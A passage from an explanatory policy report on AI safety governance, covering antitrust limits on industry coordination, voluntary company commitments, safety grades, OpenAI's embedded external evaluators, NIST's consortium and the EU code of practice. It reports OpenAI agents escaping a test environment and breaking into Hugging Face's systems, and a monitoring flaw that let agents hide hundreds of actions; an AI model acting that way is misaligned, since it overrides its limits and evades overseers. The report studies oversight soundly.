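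The 2004 statute on standards organisations offers another, weaker protection. Its "balance of interests" requirement gives the companies a selfish reason to include civil society and smaller developers, but the statute protects only the organisation, so the companies taking part would remain exposed.

Government can offer comfort in several other forms:

- **An exemption.** Congress can put certain cooperation beyond the reach of antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.
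- **General guidance.** Agencies can say in advance what they are unlikely to challenge. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so for sharing technical information about cyber threats. Their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors lapsed when the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, and AI Central found no replacement by July 2026.
- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it.

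Only the exemption would reliably stop a private lawsuit. Officials state their intentions to companies in guidance and letters, but customers or competitors can still sue for three times their losses.

The companies disagreed about how much legal assurance they needed. On 12 September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, while Lehane was defending cooperation on safety in general, which may explain part of the disagreement.

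Regulators were wary of any antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and accused the companies of "moat digging", or trying to keep out new competitors. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, the same article reports. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

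The officials are probably right about most of the standards body's planned work, since reporting incidents and certifying auditors need not involve prices, customers or launch dates. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development, on capabilities or on the timing of releases. That leaves open whether the companies could agree to a joint slowdown, which Hassabis listed among the body's possible powers, and perhaps whether they could bind one another to a waiting period before each release. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

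By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was then called, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The consumers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and leaders who endorse one another's calls for restraint have not necessarily made one.

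A Justice Department business review could bring the government back into the plan without an executive order. The department's letter would cover only the arrangement the companies had described, so officials could press for changes before signing it. They might ask the body to admit smaller developers on fair terms, keep records of its meetings and leave each company free to choose its own release dates. They would have less reason to ask that a rights group get a seat, since the review would concern the plan's effect on competition.

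## Company pledges made to governments, and the outsiders who check them

The Trump administration stayed out of the Standards Authority plan, but on 29 September 2026 it got six AI companies to sign a list of safety promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Biden administration had collected similar promises in 2023. In arrangements like these, a government brings rival companies together to make the same promises in public. The government usually can't enforce them, so outsiders often have to notice when a company breaks one.

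### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe them, the commitments covered three subjects:

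- **Safety.** Companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments.
- **Security.** They would protect their unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a copy of the model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws.
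- **Public trust.** They would label AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promise to share information included setting up or joining a forum for that purpose. Four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month, which let them keep this promise through a body they controlled.

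The first seven companies made their promises only about models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, this let a company release a model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The commitments were meant to last until laws on the same subjects took effect, and they outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

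In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories included non-American companies such as Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them.

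The Seoul signatories also promised to explain what part, if any, governments, civil society, academics and the public play in assessing the risks of their models. This promise requires only disclosure and gives no outsider the right to take part, so a company that consults nobody can keep it by saying so. That admission would still be of some use to a rights group, which could quote it.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

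The White House did not set up a system to monitor the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to score the companies from outside. They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question. For example, the commitment on harms to society became four questions, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, works on privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. The researchers excluded press reports and leaks because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score.

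The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The score is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they behave. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models of their own. Another, Meta, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so much of the commitment to protect weights did not apply to those weights.

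The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This may not mean that belonging to a coalition makes companies keep their promises. Two of the 30 questions concern a forum for sharing information, so membership probably earned points directly. The six were also among the first seven companies to sign, and most are very large, with plenty of staff to write public reports.

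A point also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, done in partnership with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore let outsiders test their models four months before they promised the White House that they would.

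Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for narrower promises, fit them to each company's business and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. Companies could report after six months on what they had done and whether they would have done it without the promise. Such a report would make broken promises easier to spot, although outsiders would still have to take a company's word about what it would otherwise have done.

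### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses experts' judgments to grade how well companies handle safety, regardless of what the companies have promised. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

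Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F. Six were academics and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided which indicators mattered most. The Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
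|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

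The index contains fairly clear evidence that Z.ai broke its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. The company had not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and the Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. A promise to publish a document is much easier to monitor than a promise to keep model weights secure, because anyone can check whether the document exists.

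The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. Outsiders could give the companies lower grades for these changes but could not hold them to their original pledges.

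The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Some of its indicators also reflect its own views. One rewards a company for answering the Institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A careful developer might reasonably reject that call. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and the reviewers could ignore them.

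OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' assessment but only a C here, and Meta scored at least 60% there but a D+ here. The figures are not directly comparable because the dates and methods differ. A company could also keep most of its promises and still get a mediocre grade if those promises were modest.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows.

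Each company promised four layers of control, according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
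3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The third layer is an improvement on 2023, when the companies promised no outside check on their pledges. But the Accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the quoted passages contain no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government, so a company could keep a damning report private without breaking its pledge.

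The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now, the Accord creates no new regulatory duties. A company that lied to customers about its audits might break consumer protection law, but that law applies with or without the Accord.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to put the Accord into practice. They set these dates, as reported by CNA, a Singaporean news channel:

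| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls on models' behaviour, including access to other computer systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

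The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can hire an auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor helps write the standards, although it would then be judging its own work. The planned Standards Authority might eventually provide common standards, since its reported tasks include certifying auditors.

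Under the Accord, government convenes the companies and asks about their progress. Civil society groups are not signatories, and the White House's account of the December meeting mentions only officials and the companies. A non-profit can take part if a company hires it as an evaluator, so the company decides which groups to let in.

### How evaluators came to work inside OpenAI

Outside testing used to take place mostly just before a release. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the teams looked at risks including cyberattacks and deception. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement, because anyone can download those models. To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the company's permission.

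Tests just before release can also miss what a model does during training or when the company's own staff use it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

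In a separate trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had to use OpenAI's devices and be accompanied by its staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

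That is a more concrete result than anything traceable to the 2023 commitments. The public learned less from it than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators published a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could search code and internal messages without requesting each item, and might find problems that nobody had thought to mention. But who would pay Anthropic's evaluators, what they could publish and who could dismiss them would depend on the agreements it signed after making the pledge.

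Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles it wanted them to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle was allowing time to fix problems before findings are published. That is normal practice for security flaws, but it is less justified when the finding is that the company ignored its own rules.

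### The four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which quoted or summarised different terms for each. The blogger thezvi collected many of these terms, along with Apollo's own account, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication | Payment |
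|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Two reports, after possible redactions | Open |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without much detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | Open |
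| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | None, under METR's general policy |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | About six weeks; selected models, test results and approved staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Open |

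METR has the most freedom to choose what to investigate. Within the selected training run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, although OpenAI admits that the work is narrower than METR proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Transluce may return in early 2027 for about eight weeks to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

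Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold facts merely because they are unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which the evaluators in the summer trial could not do.

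Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone turned off a monitor for a week in October. If Apollo has the monitor's records for that week, it can check them and report what happened. If the records fall outside the period it agreed to study, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off.

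METR is a non-profit, and Transluce launched as one in 2024. Apollo began in 2023 as a project under a non-profit sponsor, although news reports on the agreement describe it only as a research organisation. Goodfire is a business that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its role looks like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation whose main audience is the developer's own researchers provides little independent oversight.

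METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to models, and it could not do much of its work without that access. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but METR could still fear losing access. It is unclear from the reported terms whether the other three evaluators are paid.

They also don't specify who may end an agreement early. The engagements are so short that OpenAI hardly needs that power, because if it dislikes Transluce's first assessment, it can decline to arrange a second. An evaluator can also leave, which would embarrass the company, but the evaluator would lose the access it came for.

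### How independent the evaluators are

Critics found the agreements much weaker than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have failed to ask about. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team.

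OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with an outside group. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. As a former employee, he may have a grievance, but the written terms support his point that the access falls short. The dismissals may make remaining staff more cautious with evaluators, even if they were justified.

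OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. There are good reasons for some of the limits. AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors, since an organisation such as METR works with several companies. Companies also have to protect unreleased models from spies, and each additional person with full access makes that harder.

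These reasons justify supervised computers, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They don't justify letting OpenAI choose whom evaluators interview, since someone who can keep training data secret can presumably keep a conversation secret too. One possible compromise is to let evaluators talk to anyone but have a third party settle disputes over what they may publish.

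It is also unclear how far the agreements provide the audit promised in the Accord. OpenAI presents them as supporting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it, and METR's second assessment would test the monitoring directly. But thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A model might pass every test even if the company skipped the review it promised before release.

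On the six-step scale, the evaluators work jointly with OpenAI. They run tests and write reports, and OpenAI makes the final decision on which confidential evidence to publish. They are more closely involved than civil society is in the Frontier Model Forum, and they have the technical skill to make use of that involvement, but none of the reported terms lets them delay or block a release. They also study a particular kind of danger, so groups concerned with discrimination or jobs gain little from the evaluators' involvement unless those groups can get their own questions onto the agenda.

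### The Dumfries House Principles

Conveners can also come from outside elected government. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders, including Hassabis and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to Dumfries House, a Scottish country estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. It then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December.

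Ditchley said the people who worked on the text came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress. They also call for caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and accountable power over the technology.

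A charity therefore ran the drafting, which civil society does not do in any of the company-led bodies. But Ditchley specialises in bringing leaders together in private, not in representing consumers or workers. The talks were confidential, so the public cannot see what the other charities asked for or whether the companies had it removed.

The King cannot compel companies to act. His influence comes from the prestige of his position and, as one researcher told the Associated Press, from Britain not competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI. This means he can bring rival executives together, perhaps more easily than a politician they expect to regulate them.

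Ditchley presents the Principles as values against which companies and governments can judge their choices. They do not prescribe a system of regulation. Few of them could be scored the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments. To score the principle that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", for example, a researcher would first have to decide how much a company must disclose to count as transparent. In *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026), John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text and said it was up to engineers to put it into practice by testing systems and making clear who is accountable at each stage.

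Separately, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. Unlike the King, he can also ask Parliament to pass a law.

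## Two government-led processes: the US safety institute's consortium and the EU code of practice

The White House convened six companies for its Accord and left out civil society, but two other public bodies had invited both companies and civil society groups. In February 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, launched a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. Between September 2024 and July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from about a thousand participants. The consortium depended on presidential policy and on a research contract that NIST could rewrite. The code spells out duties set by a law, so it was harder to undo and companies had more reason to lobby over it.

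### Joining the US consortium

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. The areas it listed ranged from red-teaming to fairness and workforce skills, so a union or a civil rights group could qualify as well as a developer. According to NIST, more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest in 75 days. NIST had admitted over 200 of them by the launch on 8 February 2024.

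The list of first members in NIST (2024) is broader than that of any industry-led body. It includes all six companies that now belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum itself, the Partnership on AI, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. It also includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Seven banks, BP and a seed company also joined.

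Nobody was required to balance this mix of members. NIST selected them on a first-come, first-served basis from those that had sent complete letters, which favours organisations whose staff watch for government notices and can answer them quickly. But membership gave little formal power, so the proportions mattered less than they would have on a board.

Each member signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under a CRADA, the government can provide staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the partner. A fair-housing charity therefore had to pay for its own staff time, as Google did.

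### What the members worked on

In a June presentation, NIST (2024) described five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, tests of what models can do, red-teaming, and safety and security. The consortium had more than 280 members by then. They worked jointly with government scientists, which puts the consortium fairly high on the six-step scale, but NIST decided what became official guidance.

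The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a template for companies to voluntarily report how they manage AI risks, ways to improve tests for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse of models. This work is useful, but the account does not link any of it to particular members.

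The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) found that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The account of the December meeting is a small exception. Without such records, an outsider cannot tell whether the fair-housing group changed a document or merely attended while companies wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum has the same problem, so having a government body convene a group does not guarantee that its work will be documented publicly.

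The government also tests the newest models outside the consortium. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the government's testing centre examines models before release. According to NIST, a task force on national security risks includes only federal agencies, and had more than ten by May 2026. A civil society member of the consortium could help design a test without learning how any company's model performed on it. Keeping results secret is easier to defend for a test about biological weapons than for a test of racial bias.

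### The consortium after the change of president

The consortium took its priorities from President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute survived. A month later, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

In March 2025 NIST sent the institute's partners a new version of the research agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reported that it no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and that it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The new version also dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, although one of the five working groups had covered synthetic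 content.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST had expected to admit new members to the consortium that year, but it was not accepting new letters from organisations, according to a version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) updated that June. NIST reopened the consortium on 29 May 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium.

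| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind it | President Biden's executive order of 2023 | President Trump's executive order of January 2025 and his AI Action Plan, together with a 2020 statute |
| Main aim | Safe and trustworthy AI, especially the most advanced systems | Measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI |
| Groups | Generative AI risks; synthetic content; capability tests; red-teaming; safety and security | Draft testing standards; annotation for risks; evaluation methods; limitations of generative AI; documentation; chemical and biological security |

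Some of the consortium's work survived. NIST said it was restarting the group on chemical and biological security, and three of the other five groups deal with testing and evaluation, which any safety programme needs. A company that wants a reliable test for dangerous abilities may have faced little more than a delay.

The fair-housing group has probably lost more. One of the new groups has "bias effects" in its name, but NIST is running it with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Its listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks on models. An organisation that joined to stop software from turning away Black tenants would find its subject covered only indirectly. It might do better in the group on risks and impacts.

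Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, says the amendment limits members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph. "Any further public statements should not be made," it says, and NIST "will take appropriate action" if members make them. Members may repost announcements on social media if NIST is the original source. A member planning an opinion article must send the draft to NIST so that the agency's press office can "review and clear" it.

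Some of this is reasonable. The prescribed paragraph says that NIST does not endorse anyone's products, and a software firm might otherwise use its membership in advertisements. But a ban on claiming endorsement would have been enough to prevent that. The actual rule means that a rights group that thinks the consortium has abandoned fairness cannot say so as a member without asking the agency it is criticising. On this point, NIST gives critics less freedom than some companies have. Access Now faced no comparable rule when it publicly attacked the Partnership on AI, at least after it had resigned.

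A new government is entitled to change what its agencies work on, and voters may have wanted this change, but the members had no vote on it. The AI companies among them had other ways to reach officials, such as the testing agreements. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, more than a year and a half after the Maryland meeting. NIST tells applicants that it chose the current subjects to match domestic priorities and may change them again.

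### How the EU code came to be written

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies may use to show that they comply.

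The Act gives model providers and civil society different roles. It allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses may "support the process". It also gave providers a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

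The Commission did not let the companies hold the pen. It appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most came from universities and a few from non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The drafting then went through the same cycle several times:

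1. The chairs wrote a draft and the Commission published it.
2. Participants sent written comments. For the first draft they had two weeks.
3. The chairs discussed the draft with the working groups and met the model providers in separate workshops.
4. The chairs revised the text and decided which comments to accept.

Drafts of the EU code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. It was about two months late, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that businesses were meanwhile pressing the Commission to postpone enforcement of the AI Act, but the Commission refused.

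### Two opposite complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profits that monitor lobbying, concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported their findings and added that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code. The largest providers had workshops with the chairs as well as this support from the US government, while a charity had one written submission among hundreds.

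Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical commentary, adds that providers had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, this was a greater advantage than the workshops, because providers could propose exact changes to the current wording while everyone else commented on a version the chairs might already have abandoned.

The Commission had announced the workshops in July 2024, before the drafting began. It explained that the code was addressed mainly to the providers, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants. This is a reasonable case for some separate meetings, because only the providers know how long a proposed test would take, and they may not want to discuss their security in front of competitors and a thousand other people. But the Commission's explanation does not justify letting some participants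 see a newer draft than others.

The two non-profits also objected that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule them. They said the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

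Industry lobbyists made the opposite complaint. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and said that members of civil society were leading the working groups. Most of the chairs were academics, so that description is loose, but the paper was right that none of them were company employees.

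Both complaints can be true, since they concern different kinds of influence. The companies could not write the text or vote it down, but they could refuse to sign it. Charities did not have that option because the code did not ask them to sign anything. A voluntary code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the chairs had to write with that in mind.

### How discrimination moved through the drafts

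The list of risks that every provider of a highly capable model must assess was one of the most disputed parts of the code. The list at first included large-scale discrimination.

| Version | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, but limited to illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of further risks that companies could choose to consider |
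| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that every provider must assess, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others |

The four compulsory risks in the final code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The legal argument depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, discrimination does not qualify, because a crude hiring program from ten years ago can rank women below men, so the danger does not arise from a model being advanced. The narrow reading does cover help with designing a virus, which older models could not provide.

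The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) rejected this reading, pointing out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination, along with harm to privacy, as examples of the risks in question. A preamble can guide the reading of an EU law but cannot override its articles, so neither side had a conclusive argument. The rights groups' position also has practical support, because an employer that uses a chatbot to sort applications usually cannot inspect the data that trained it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that prejudices in that data get built into the model, where the developer is best placed to find them.

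According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission in March that the drafts were narrowing a law agreed by elected legislators, a "dangerous, undemocratic move". 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), sent in April, quoted an international scientific report on AI safety that treats biased output as an established harm of general-purpose AI. Bengio, one of the code's chairs, had led that report.

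The final text gave these critics part of what they wanted. For example, under the third draft, a developer whose model rates job applications lower when they come from women could have ignored the optional list. Under the final code, it has to consider whether its model poses a risk to fundamental rights. It can still decide that the risk is not systemic and go no further, which it cannot do for risks involving biological weapons.

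It is harder to say whose comments changed the provision. The two non-profits blame company pressure for the weakening of the code, and the providers had the access to apply it. But the chairs may have reached the narrow legal reading on their own. The partial reversal followed the protests, so the protests probably helped. But it happened between March and July, when the Commission published no new draft for comment, so outsiders cannot trace it to a particular meeting or letter.

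Even so, the EU drafts allowed people to object in time. The chairs demoted discrimination in a public draft, and critics had four months to contest the change. NIST removed "AI fairness" from its research agreement the same month, but that change came in a contract sent to partners.

### Who signed, and what signing does

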